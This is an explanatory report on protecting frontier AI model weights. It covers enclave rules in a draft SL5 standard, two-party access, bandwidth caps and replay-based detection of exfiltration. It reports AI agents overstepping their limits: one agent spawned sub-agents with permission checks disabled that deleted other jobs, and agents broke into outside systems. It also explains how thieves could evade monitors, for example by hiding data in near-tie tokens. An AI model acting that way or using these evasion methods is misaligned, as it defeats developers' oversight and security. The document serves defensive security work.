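The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), describes a method in which each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model. The software divides the model into 24 fragments. At every step, each group sends one fragment to a central program, the syncer, and receives an updated one, so data equal to a whole model crosses the links every 24 steps. The syncer keeps a complete set of weights on machines without accelerators, so the check described earlier,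 which compares the register with the bill for accelerators, would miss that copy.

The method makes it easy to add idle chips at distant sites for a few hours. In a test on a small model, Douillard, Rush and colleagues intermittently raised the number of groups from 4 to 16, which cut training time by 38 percent. Each group holds a full copy of the weights, so the number of copies also quadrupled. A developer would have to decide whether the time saved justifies protecting each extra site to the same level as the first.

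Guo and Tomlinson warn that connections between sites expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept traffic or insert themselves between the two ends. Encryption and mutual identity checks address both risks, but they don't help if an attacker already controls a machine at one end. A thief could transfer the 4 TB model in less than two hours over a link of 5 gigabits per second, which is slow by training standards.

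### The draft rule of one facility per enclave

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues comes close to ruling out training across several sites for the most sensitive models. It confines these models to weight enclaves, which are isolated zones containing the systems that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave must sit in a single physical facility. A developer may have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave (a later section discusses the cap). Anything too large to send at that rate must travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive carried between sites.

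The rule applies only to weights. A wider SL5 network, with no connection to outside systems, may link offices and data centers in different cities. Traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. The draft also requires hardened, alarmed conduits for enclave traffic that leaves the secured area, including encrypted traffic between buildings. This requirement suggests that neighboring buildings on one campus, as in Meta's design, might qualify as a single facility.

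For distant sites, Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may make distributed training infeasible. They suggest one speculative alternative, reinforcement learning in which sites exchange gradients once a day by physical delivery. A drive can carry enough data, since delivering 28 TB a day is equivalent to running a 2.6-gigabit-per-second link continuously, which is within the range that Google DeepMind used. The problem is the delay between exchanges. With 20-second steps, Decoupled DiLoCo would exchange a whole model's worth of data about 180 times a day, while a daily courier would do so once. Douillard, Rush and colleagues synchronized each fragment every 24 steps in all of their experiments, so there is little evidence from them on whether training would still work with gaps of more than 4,000 steps.

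Sending weights by courier also creates new copies to protect. Open Security Architecture's *MP-05 Media Transport* reproduces a US government control that allows only authorized personnel to transport storage media. Google Cloud's *Security and encryption* describes one way to protect the data itself, in a service that ships customers' files on physical devices. Google never stores the encryption key during the transfer, makes the old data unreadable when the device comes back, and physically destroys failed drives that cannot be erased. A developer moving weights would need at least these protections and should record every drive in its register.

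Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the rule needs to be so strict. They list as an open question whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the most capable states, "even with multiple validated inline encryptors in series", and they invite evidence either way. If such links prove safe enough, the draft could allow enclaves to exchange data over them. It would then also need a new way to limit theft, because an attacker who controlled the machines at both ends could steal the weights over a link fast enough for training. According to *Open Questions*, a web page that accompanies the draft, the task force has also not settled how to provide backups for encryption devices, which should block all traffic when they fail. Without a backup, a broken device could cut off a whole site from the run.

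Developers choose sites and power supplies years in advance, so they cannot easily wait to learn whether the links between distant sites can be secured. A company that spreads its capacity over many such sites is relying on being able to secure those links. If it can't, it would have to train an SL5 model in its largest single facility, or send data between sites by courier and accept the delays.

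## Letting engineers and AI agents work without copying the weights

Programs have to read a model's weights to train, serve or study it, but the person who starts the program usually wants only the results. A developer can let the program read the weights in a guarded place and send the person a score, a chart or an error message, so far fewer employees need to be able to copy the weights.

### Which jobs need the numbers themselves

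Thiergart and colleagues name four kinds of work that need direct access to the weights: training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its answers). The machines running this work need that access, but the people using them often don't.

| Work | What the program reads | What the person usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | All the weights | Progress charts, test scores, error messages |
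| Inference engineering | All the weights | Speed, memory use, a check that answers are still right |
| Debugging | Some or all of the weights | Logs, and occasionally a few of the numbers |
| Evaluation | The model's answers | Answers and scores |
| Interpretability | The weights and the model's intermediate results | Summaries, and sometimes a great many numbers |

Evaluation is the easiest job to separate from the weights, because testers can send the model requests just as customers do. Tests that involve retraining the model can run as training jobs that return only scores. (A later section covers outside testers.)

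Inference engineers make the model run faster or on new chips. They can do much of this with random numbers arranged like the real weights, because a chip multiplies matrices at nearly the same speed whatever values they contain. They need the real weights to measure how much accuracy a quantized version loses. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, they also need the real weights to find out which parts are used most. Both measurements can run automatically and return a few figures.

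Debugging is less predictable. An engineer can usually rerun a failing request inside the guarded zone with more detailed logs. But a fault like the one at Meta, which corrupted 32 parameters in a row, might be hard to understand without seeing some of their values. In that case, the interface could show only the damaged block, which is a few hundred bytes.

Interpretability researchers need the most data. They study activations, the intermediate results that a model computes for each token. In an illustrative model with 100 layers, each producing 16,000 numbers of 2 bytes, every token yields 3.2 MB of activations. A short page of text, about 300 tokens, yields nearly 1 GB. Letting researchers run their own analysis next to the weights is more practical than sending them that data.

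A researcher who can run any code and take away any output could output the weights. If each person's output is capped at 1 GB a day, one person would need 4,000 days, or about 11 years, to take out a 4 TB model. A thief with a hundred stolen accounts would need only 40 days, so the interface also needs a cap on total output. Neither cap protects the developer's training methods, which, as RAND points out, can leak through a screen that someone else can see.

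### Controls on direct access

Some employees will still need to open the weights occasionally. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company's models need as they become more capable. An October 2024 entry in the policy's public change log (Anthropic, 2026) describes non-binding plans for a level of protection called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is different from RAND's SL3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the protections in place by May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4.

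The 2024 plan began by removing standing access, so that no employee's account could open the weights by default. Anyone who needed them would request a temporary grant with only the permissions the task required. Suppose an engineer needs the weights twice a month, for four hours each time. With standing access, a thief who took over the engineer's account could read the weights during any of the month's 730 hours. With grants that expire automatically, the thief could read them during only 8 hours, about 1 percent of the month.

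The thief could also request a new grant, so a second person has to approve each one. Under the two-party control that Anthropic reported in May 2025, an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval at the time of the request. The grant then expires after a limited time. The key works only with the genuine login page, so a thief can't use a fake page to capture a usable login.

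Other controls protect the computers and code. Employees' machines run only programs on an approved list, which blocks much malware however it arrives. For its most sensitive code, Anthropic requires additional reviews of some changes, cryptographic signatures that show who made each change, and a designated team responsible for each critical part. It uses Claude to help review routine changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) also describes automatic tests that check whether new code has broken a security rule, such as one that bars two machines from exchanging data.

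Logging and decoys are meant to catch what the other controls miss. Anthropic collects security records in one place, where software searches them for unusual activity. The 2024 plan also included fake model weights as decoys. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so an alarm from one is much more likely to be real than an alarm about unusual behavior. In May 2025 the company confirmed that it was using honeypots, the general term for such decoys.

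These measures were among more than 100 new controls, and 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related jobs. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design, but the public account is the company's own. The February report lists ten notable controls, including a rule that privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that the next report lists the same ten and withholds caveats on six without identifying them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how completely the listed controls work.

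### One request from start to finish

Suppose a model gives garbled answers on a new type of chip. An engineer reruns the failing requests through the interface and traces the fault to one layer, but needs that layer's weights to find the cause. If the interface were less capable, engineers would need direct access to the weights for many ordinary faults, and the rest of the process would have to handle far more access requests.

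The engineer opens the request form on a company laptop, touches the security key and writes a reason. The touch confirms that someone with the key is present, but the engineer could still be dishonest or the laptop infected with malware. The reason is useful only if it is specific enough for the approver to check. A fault number, a layer and a time limit can be checked, while "debugging" would fit almost any request.

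A colleague then reads the request and approves it, but approval can easily become automatic. If an approver handles 40 requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious, they will see a malicious one about once every 250 working days. Anthropic describes a similar problem with employees who approve commands for its coding tool, Claude Code. Their reviews seemed weak even when a harmful command was thinly disguised, probably because nearly all the commands they saw were harmless. A developer can reduce the number of requests, choose approvers who understand the work, and rotate them so that two dishonest colleagues can't always pair up.

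The system now issues a grant that covers one layer for four hours and works only from an approved device and network. A common mistake is to grant more access than the job requires, such as the whole model for a week, to avoid a second request. Expiry ends the engineer's access but does not delete anything copied in the meantime, so the grant should let the engineer view the weights without saving them elsewhere.

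An engineer who needs to examine one layer of a model runs a diagnostic program that a reviewer has checked and signed. The signature does not help if the reviewer missed something. When the engineer's temporary access expires, software compares the log with the access request. If the request was for one layer and the log shows that all 100 were read, the software should raise an alarm. This check works only if the engineer cannot edit the log and someone responds to the alarms.

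This process is hardest to follow in an emergency. A company loses money every minute its model is down, so most companies keep some way around their normal controls in case no approver answers. In May 2025, Anthropic said it was still working to resolve and reduce "exceptions and bypasses to our controls". A safer emergency route would still require two people, both on call, and would alert the security team immediately, expire within an hour and lead to a review the next day. It should first offer restarting replicas or rolling back the software, which solve many outages without anyone seeing the weights.

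An assessor can learn from such a system's records how many people can request access, what share of requests approvers refuse, how long a grant typically lasts, and how many exceptions are still open after a month. A refusal rate of zero over thousands of requests suggests that approvers aren't reading them. The security team can test this by planting requests that approvers ought to refuse and counting how many they approve.

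### Staff levels and signed code in the draft SL5 standard

At the highest security level, Thiergart and colleagues would control who may hold such jobs and what those people may open. Their draft assigns every position in the company one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), based on the position's access to protected models and critical systems. The draft leaves the full definitions to a separate document but gives these main differences between the levels.

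| Level | Who or what it covers | Obligations and checks |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary company access | Standard confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring, new screening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | More access than SenL-1 | The same kind of agreement, with periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | More access again | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
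| SenL-4 | Highly sensitive roles below custodian | Interviews with the employee and references, notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights | Intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving the company, new screening every 13 months |

Each level adds to the obligations of the one below. At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in any two-party authorization that involves the weights. Only custodians may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two authorized people must be there at all times. A vendor's repair technician would need a custodian with them throughout the visit, so in practice the number of custodians limits how fast a site can fix its machines.

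Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. But a company can't search government intelligence files, and in their draft Thiergart and colleagues describe private vetting as inherently limited. They leave open whether it can ever be good enough for SL5 or whether governments must help. They present two-party authorization partly as a way to compensate for this weakness.

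The draft allows only tested, signed code to run beside the weights, which also rules out interactive coding there. Researchers often work interactively, typing a command and seeing the result before typing the next one. If testing and signing took half a day for each attempt, an investigation that needed ten attempts would take a week instead of an afternoon.

Signed programs can still be dangerous in combination. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone could move data out by chaining together individually harmless operations, and that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. A developer might address this by permitting only larger, fixed programs that reviewers have checked as a whole. This wouldn't require new features from chip companies, but it would make the developer's own software more complicated.

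Anthropic has started to measure how much such restrictions reduce productivity. According to its safety roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), early discussions had left the company skeptical in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, though without matching physical security, and had run real workloads in it to measure this effect. It now plans to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon.

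### Which insiders Anthropic's policy covers

Anthropic's controls make it harder for its own staff to steal the weights, but the company does not claim they would stop every employee. Until May 2025, the only insider threat its ASL-3 policy excluded was "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2, effective May 14, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 that month.

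Anthropic's term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it refers to access, not skill. A basic insider has no access to systems that process weights, while a sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request it for a limited time. Every employee who can use the two-party system therefore counts as sophisticated, regardless of skill. The system still makes theft harder for these employees, but the ASL-3 standard does not guarantee that it will stop them. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop an employee with access, so a reader who treats ASL-3 and SL3 as equivalent would overestimate Anthropic's stated protection.

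Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, rewrote the whole policy. It moved the safety levels into an appendix of notes, and the company now describes its protections in regular risk reports. The February report calls the earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid" but keeps the exclusion of sophisticated insiders. It explains the exclusion more frankly, saying that defending against such insiders and the most capable state attackers would need more investment in security than the company had yet made.

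When Anthropic announced ASL-3 in May 2025, it left stronger measures against sophisticated insiders for future work. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 report still left them out of scope and said that no frontier developer met that bar. Anthropic has not expanded its commitment, though it may have improved its defenses without feeling able to promise more. A later section covers the dispute over whether a cloud company's staff should count as insiders.

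Better records could help with the people the standard leaves out. Anthropic's roadmap sets a goal of moving toward an "eyes on everything" state by January 1, 2027, in which the company would have complete, central records of all its critical AI development. It plans to have AI search them for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders. A log of weight access shows that an engineer opened a layer. Fuller records could also show that nobody had reported a fault in that layer, or that the engineer had changed a related program the day before. These records would be valuable to a spy and intrusive for staff, so they need strict access rules of their own.

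### When AI agents do the engineering

The roadmap counts AI models among the insiders to watch. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands and editing files, often for hours without help. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that such models will pose the same insider risks as human staff. An agent can do as much damage by misunderstanding an instruction as by pursuing a goal of its own. The paper's argument does not depend on whether a model has intentions, because it uses a US government definition under which an insider can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly".

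Several of the controls for people don't work on agents. Developers can't check an agent's references or deter it with the threat of losing its career, so they have to test its behavior instead. An agent also can't touch a security key to confirm a login, and it often works with the permissions of the employee who started it. Giving each agent its own account, with fewer permissions than that employee, limits the damage it can do and lets developers tell from the log whether the agent or the employee took an action.

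Two-party authorization also has to change when the parties are AI agents. Two copies of one model have identical weights, so they may well make the same mistake at the same moment, which two people are unlikely to do. One copy's approval of another's request is therefore weak evidence that the request is safe, and a person should still approve access to the weights. In February, Anthropic expected that, without further safeguards, it would give Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, no more permissions than a single human insider has. When thousands of agents run at once, the developer has to limit what all copies can reach in total as well as what each can reach, because together they could do what none could do alone.

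Agents also work faster than people can check their work. Most users of Claude Code at Anthropic let it change code without asking each time. The company therefore uses another model to look for harmful actions. In February, that model flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Software filtered and summarized these, and a researcher read around 20 full records. In tests, the supervising model caught 91 percent of 187 subtle attacks that Anthropic had simulated, and between 98 and 100 percent in two smaller sets from outside researchers. Real attacks might look different, and even if the model caught 91 percent of them, it would miss about one in eleven.

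An accident at Anthropic illustrates the risk from borrowed permissions. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. A forgotten line of old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, giving them powers that a person would have needed approval for. One of these agents deleted many other jobs, though Anthropic believes it was trying to delete only its own. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass.

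Agents have also broken into other organizations' systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how OpenAI's agents jointly hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests, with their usual cybersecurity safeguards deliberately turned off. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Developers should therefore design access controls to withstand an agent that tries to get around them.

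The layout in the draft SL5 standard would separate AI agents from the weights, although the standard does not yet include measures specifically against misaligned models. The model runs inside the enclave, because its weights are there, while the experiments it writes run outside, in confined environments with few permissions. An agent can do a lot of research this way without being able to read its own weights. If it writes an improvement to the training or serving software, that code must pass the same tests and receive the same signature as a person's code before it can enter the enclave. As agents write more of this code, human reviewers will have to work faster, leave more checking to other models, or let changes wait.

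## Limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold weights

Access controls can fail, so a developer also has to plan for an attacker who already controls a machine that holds the weights. The size of the file then becomes a defense. A page of text takes a few kilobytes, while the 8-bit version of the illustrative model takes 2 TB. An outbound limit, or egress limit, makes the connection out of the machine only fast enough to carry answers, so sending out the weights takes a long time even if nobody notices the theft.

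**time to copy the weights = size of the file ÷ rate at which data can leave**

| Cap on outgoing data | Data per day | Time for 2 TB | Time for 1 TB (the 4-bit version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 KB per second | 8.6 GB | 231 days | 116 days |
| 1 MB per second | 86 GB | 23 days | 12 days |
| 10 MB per second | 864 GB | 2.3 days | 28 hours |
| 100 MB per second | 8.6 TB | 5.6 hours | 2.8 hours |

At 1 MB per second, the security team has more than three weeks to notice the theft and cut the connection, whereas at 100 MB per second a thief could finish overnight while the staff are away. The lower rate still carries plenty of text, about 250,000 tokens per second, since a token averages about four characters, or 4 bytes.

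The cap's main advantage is that it holds however the attacker got in, while most other controls depend on someone having foreseen the method of attack. But Brown, Rivera and colleagues found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that a thief can compress weights well beyond the formats developers use for serving, so any cap needs a wide margin. A developer that wants 100 days of warning and allows a tenfold margin would plan as if the file were 0.2 TB and set the cap at 23 KB per second, enough for about 5,800 tokens per second.

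### How scale strains the limit

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 proposal from the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, went further and considered limiting the total data a model's servers send out over the model's lifetime. Its argument was economic. A developer that wants the most capable model for its money trains it on about 20 tokens per parameter. If the developer expected customers to use far more tokens than that, it would do better to spend more on training a better model. The total output of a company's best model should therefore be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than the model. The proposal put the chance that limits could cheaply stop all theft short of a physical break-in at about 25 percent, and the chance that they would be a useful line of defense at about 60 percent.

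A popular model now produces too much text for a lifetime limit. Take a fleet that generates a trillion output tokens a day:

**1 trillion tokens × 4 bytes = 4 TB a day**

The fleet would send out 4 TB of answers a day, twice the size of the 2 TB weights file. A cap on outgoing data high enough to let the answers out would also let out the whole file in 12 hours. Over a year, the fleet would send out 1,460 TB, or 730 times the size of the file.

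Real volumes are uncertain but seem to be of this order. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that OpenAI outputs about 1 TB of text a day, extrapolating from the traffic of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. A reader replied with 2025 figures for OpenAI and Google, allowed for growth, and estimated 1 to 10 TB per data center per day, for models of 1 to 10 TB. Both estimates rest on guesses, such as the reader's assumption that a tenth of all processed tokens are output.

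Each of the 6,250 replicas in the inventory's fleet sends out only 0.64 GB of this traffic a day.

| Where the cap sits | Normal output per day | Time for 2 TB at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Around the whole fleet | 4 TB | 12 hours |
| Around one of 20 regions | 200 GB | 10 days |
| Around one replica | 0.64 GB | 8.6 years |

These times assume perfectly even traffic. Customers send more requests at some hours than others, so a real cap must be set above the average. If the cap is five times the average, the time for one replica falls to about 20 months and the time for the whole fleet to 2.4 hours.

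### Where the cap has to sit

A useful cap on outbound data has to apply to each replica or small group of replicas. It must cover every connection that leaves the group, including those to other machines in the same building. Otherwise an attacker on one replica could pass pieces of the weights to hundreds of neighboring machines and send them out from there.

The attacker must also be unable to raise the cap. An attacker who controls the server can remove a limit set in its software. Enforcing the limit on a separate network device with its own administrators is better, and using a physically slow link is better still. Old 10-megabit Ethernet, for example, carries at most 1.25 MB per second, so sending 2 TB would take over 18 days whatever software was running. Redwood Research suggests splitting the light in the outgoing fiber so that several independent devices can each count the data.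 The devices could come from different manufacturers and show their totals on a screen instead of connecting to a network, which would make it hard to tamper with all of them.

Per-replica caps do much less against an attacker on many machines, because each machine can send a different piece of the weights without exceeding its own limit. At the average rate, an attacker on 100 replicas would need 31 days, and one on 1,000 would need about three. Such an attacker is plausible because all replicas usually run the same software, so one malicious update could reach them all. To reduce this risk, developers can release updates to a few replicas at a time and give regions separate administrators. They can also compare the amount of data leaving a region with the usage billed there. If a region billed customers for 50 billion tokens, about 200 GB of text should have left it, and a total of 260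 GB would need explaining.

A cap on data leaving the replicas doesn't protect the regional store that supplies them. If 208 replicas reload the model each day, as in the earlier example, up to 416 TB a day moves from stores to replicas, about a hundred times the volume of the answers. A low cap on that traffic would stop the service. The store needs a strict list of permitted destinations instead, and both the store and the replicas should sit behind the boundary where the cap applies.

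### Anthropic's limits and the draft SL5 control

In May 2025, Anthropic said it had put preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth as part of its ASL-3 protections. Its systems can block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use that might be a theft of weights. The company expects to lower the limits until even a thief with significant control of its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. It has not published the limits, so outsiders cannot work out how long they would delay a theft. To set them, staff had to find out which data was leaving the company's systems and why, which also improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks.

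The draft SL5 standard requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave weight enclaves. This requirement is in control SC-7(10), which Thiergart and colleagues adapted from NIST's general rule on preventing data theft. Developers must also watch for hidden messages and unusual traffic, but the cap should hold even if an attacker evades every monitor. The draft gives no figure for the cap, so each developer chooses one low enough that theft would take unacceptably long for an attacker, given the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

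For this control, the draft explicitly assumes that the models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where that is false, it requires "alternative controls" but doesn't name any. The fleet with 4 TB of daily output clearly breaks the assumption if it sits behind one boundary. A research team that uses the model internally and sends out 10 GB a day easily satisfies it, and Thiergart and colleagues mainly have this kind of use in mind.

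They suggest several ways to send out less data. Systems that exchange large amounts of data with the model can move inside the enclave, and programs there can summarize results before releasing them. The enclave can also hold back the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes four tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer, holding back the reasoning cuts the outgoing text by 80 percent. A research model could send out a short plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside could write the code. Each of these methods has a drawback. For instance, an outside researcher who wants to know why a model gave a strange answer may need the reasoning that stayed inside.

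SC-7(10) also requires regular tests, which give an assessor a simple way to check the cap. Staff place a file of random data inside the enclave and try to get it out by every route they can find. With a cap of 1 MB per second, a 10 GB file should take at least 2.8 hours. If it arrives sooner, some route bypasses the cap.

### Images, logs, updates and other exceptions

Text is compact, so a cap designed for text leaves little room for other media. A 1 MB image takes as much data as 250,000 tokens. If the fleet gives 2 billion answers a day and 1 percent of them include such an image, the images add 20 TB to the 4 TB of text. Brown and colleagues model a user who receives ten pages of text and 30 minutes of voice a day. At 32 kilobits per second, the voice takes about 270 times as much data as the text. A single video stream at 5 megabits per second would use over half of a cap of 1 MB per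 second.

A developer can avoid much of this by splitting the work between two models. The most capable model writes a short description or script, which leaves through the narrow link, and a smaller model outside turns it into an image or speech. If the most capable model produces the images itself, the developer has to either accept a higher cap on outbound data or keep that feature off the machines with the most sensitive weights.

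Logs are easier to overlook than the model's answers because customers never see them. Servers send errors, temperatures, timings and sometimes whole conversations to monitoring systems elsewhere, which can add up to more data than the answers. Memory dumps are a particular risk because software often uploads them automatically in crash reports. Developers can keep detailed logs inside the boundary and let out only short records in a fixed format, such as a count of errors per minute. Engineers who need more detail can examine the logs inside.

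Software updates mostly flow inward, so they use little of the outgoing allowance. A strictly one-way link could carry them, as a later section explains. But an update could change the cap itself, so the device that enforces the cap should not accept updates from the servers it limits.

Transfers of new model versions are the largest exception. A finished model has to leave the training site, and at 1 MB per second each 2 TB copy would take 23 days. The draft SL5 standard specifies encrypted drives for such transfers. A developer that uses a fast connection instead should require two people to open it, allow only one destination and one file, and close it once the expected number of bytes has passed. If staff forgot to close it, the other caps would no longer protect the weights.

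### Making the answers smaller

If answers take less space, the developer can lower the cap on outgoing data without turning customers away. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how far answers can be compressed. One method puts the same small language model on both sides of the boundary. The small model predicts each next token of the answer, and the sender transmits only enough information to correct the prediction, so predictable words take almost no data. The developer can use a small model whose theft would do little harm.

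On real chatbot conversations, this reduced answers to 18 percent of their size when stored as token numbers from the model's vocabulary. Fine-tuning versions of the small model for different topics, and choosing one based on the customer's prompt, brought this to 10 percent. Token numbers take about 2 bytes each, half as much as the plain text, so the compressed answers are about one-twentieth the size of the text. The fleet's 4 TB a day would shrink to about 0.2 TB, and at that rate a thief would need 10 days instead of 12 hours to take 2 TB from the whole fleet. But the two copies of the small model must make exactly the same predictions, and tiny differences in arithmetic between machines can make an answer unreadable.

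Rinberg and colleagues also tested a method that sends far less data, based on the game of twenty questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. A stronger model, Claude Opus, replies, and Haiku revises its draft. Only the ten replies cross the boundary, one bit each. The method fixed 23 to 72 percent of the answers that Haiku had got wrong and Opus had got right on easier tests, and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

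Much of that gain did not come from Opus. On a set of school mathematics problems, Haiku fixed 19 percent when it answered its own questions and 23 percent when Opus answered them. Opus was also given the correct solution, which it would not have in real use. According to the forum post that accompanies the paper, the method is not ready for production. For the longer term, Rinberg and colleagues propose a layered design in which the most capable models have the tightest limits and communicate only through weaker ones. They note that this would help little if every model above a certain size were equally dangerous.

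### Checking answers by replaying them

A cap limits how much data leaves but doesn't control what that data contains. To use the whole allowance, a thief would have to replace every answer with pieces of the weights, and customers would complain within minutes. The greater worry is an attacker who hides a little stolen data in each of many normal-looking answers. Inference verification, which checks that answers came from the stated model run in the stated way, makes this harder.

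One way to look for data hidden in a model's answers is to check how the software picked each token. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting number called the seed. Anyone who has the weights, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which token the software should have picked. A server that hides data in its answers has to pick a different token at least some of the time.

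Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, turned this into a design with three parts:

- **Logging.** The server that deals with customers records every prompt, answer and seed in a log that nobody can alter.
- **Replay.** A separate, trusted machine picks some of these records at random and runs them through its own copy of the model.
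- **Scoring.** Software rates how likely an honest server would have been to pick each token, and passes suspicious cases to the security team.

Replaying an answer takes less compute than generating it, because a model writes one token at a time but can read a finished answer in a single pass, which uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently. The sample can also be small. If 1 percent of answers contain hidden data, 460 random checks have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, regardless of the fleet's size. If only one answer in a million contains hidden data, reaching the same chance takes about 4.6 million checks.

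Uncompromised servers do not always reproduce their own answers, which complicates the scoring. Accelerators round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they are handling, which can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. When Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to an OpenAI model 1,000 times with the same seed, about 5 percent of the points in the answers had more than one continuation. The figure was 0.2 percent for a Llama model on a machine they controlled. The scoring has to tolerate these near-ties, so a careful thief would hide stolen data in them.

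Rinberg and colleagues tested two Llama and two Qwen models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, giving each 500 real chatbot prompts. They calculated the most information that any attacker could hide in tokens the verifier would accept, but did not stage a theft. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, this was less than 0.5 percent of what an unchecked server could send, which would slow a thief at least 200-fold. Stealing a 1 TB model from a server that sends out 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

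The paper gives the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1 percent in its abstract and as 0.01 percent in its list of contributions. Even the lower rate is a problem at scale because it applies to each token. If a developer replayed 1 percent of a trillion daily tokens, the security team would get a million false alarms a day. Software would have to combine them, and the paper doesn't explain how.

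The design also works only if the attacker cannot control the verifier, predict which answers it will check, or influence the random numbers. The log must be complete, and the server must have no other way to send signals, such as the timing of its replies. The verifier is one more machine with a copy of the weights, but it only has to report a verdict on each answer, so its outbound limit can be extremely low.

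Verification cannot replace the cap, because the weights could be gone before anyone had studied the replayed answers. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a thief could take over 10,000 servers and have each send out one ten-thousandth of the file. In the illustrative fleet, each of the 6,250 replicas would have to send only 320 MB. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues would use both defenses on the model's answers because they see answers as the one channel that a developer can't easily restrict.

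### Combining weak evidence from many answers

A patient thief may alter so few tokens that no single answer looks suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, published in October, therefore built a monitor that adds up weak evidence over time. It treats each answer as a small bet that the server is cheating. The score starts at 1 and changes after every answer:

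**new score = old score × (1 + λ × (A − q))**

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The number q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets using only earlier answers. If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and an ordinary one halves it. With an honest server, these changes cancel out on average, so the score tends not to grow. The monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for how far a token must be from a near-tie to count as suspicious.

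The monitor raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. For an honest server, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5 percent, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 0.5 percent for the possibility that q was too low brings the limit to 1 percent over the server's lifetime. A developer with a separate monitor on each of 6,250 replicas could therefore expect at most about 62 false alarms in all, which a security team could investigate.

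Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models against two kinds of simulated attacker, with and without access to the seed. They drew 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each setting. The attacker with the seed leaked data at three different rates.

| Model | Attacker without the seed: answers before the alarm (median) | Attacker with the seed: share of streams caught at the low, middle and high rates |
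|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The monitor caught every stream from the attacker without the seed and never raised a false alarm. An attacker with the seed can find the near-ties and change only those tokens, so the changes look like honest rounding errors. The last two models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their honest answers differed from the replay three to four times as often as those of the other two, which made the attacker's changes harder to distinguish from normal errors. Four models are too few to show that this design is the cause, but the possibility is a concern because very large models such as Kimi K3 also use it.

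For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues ran the 2025 scoring rule with an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It missed every attack without the seed and raised a false alarm on every matching honest stream. They chose this alarm policy themselves because the 2025 paper doesn't specify one. The result shows that a single token is a poor trigger for an alarm, but it does not disprove the earlier calculation of how much data a thief could hide.

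The 1 percent guarantee depends on the developer estimating q while it knows the server is clean, and measuring it again whenever the model, the hardware, the serving software or the mix of customers' questions changes. A company that updates its serving software every week would have to repeat the measurement each time. All the streams for each model also came from one set of 250 test answers, so they are weak evidence of how the monitor would behave over months of real traffic.

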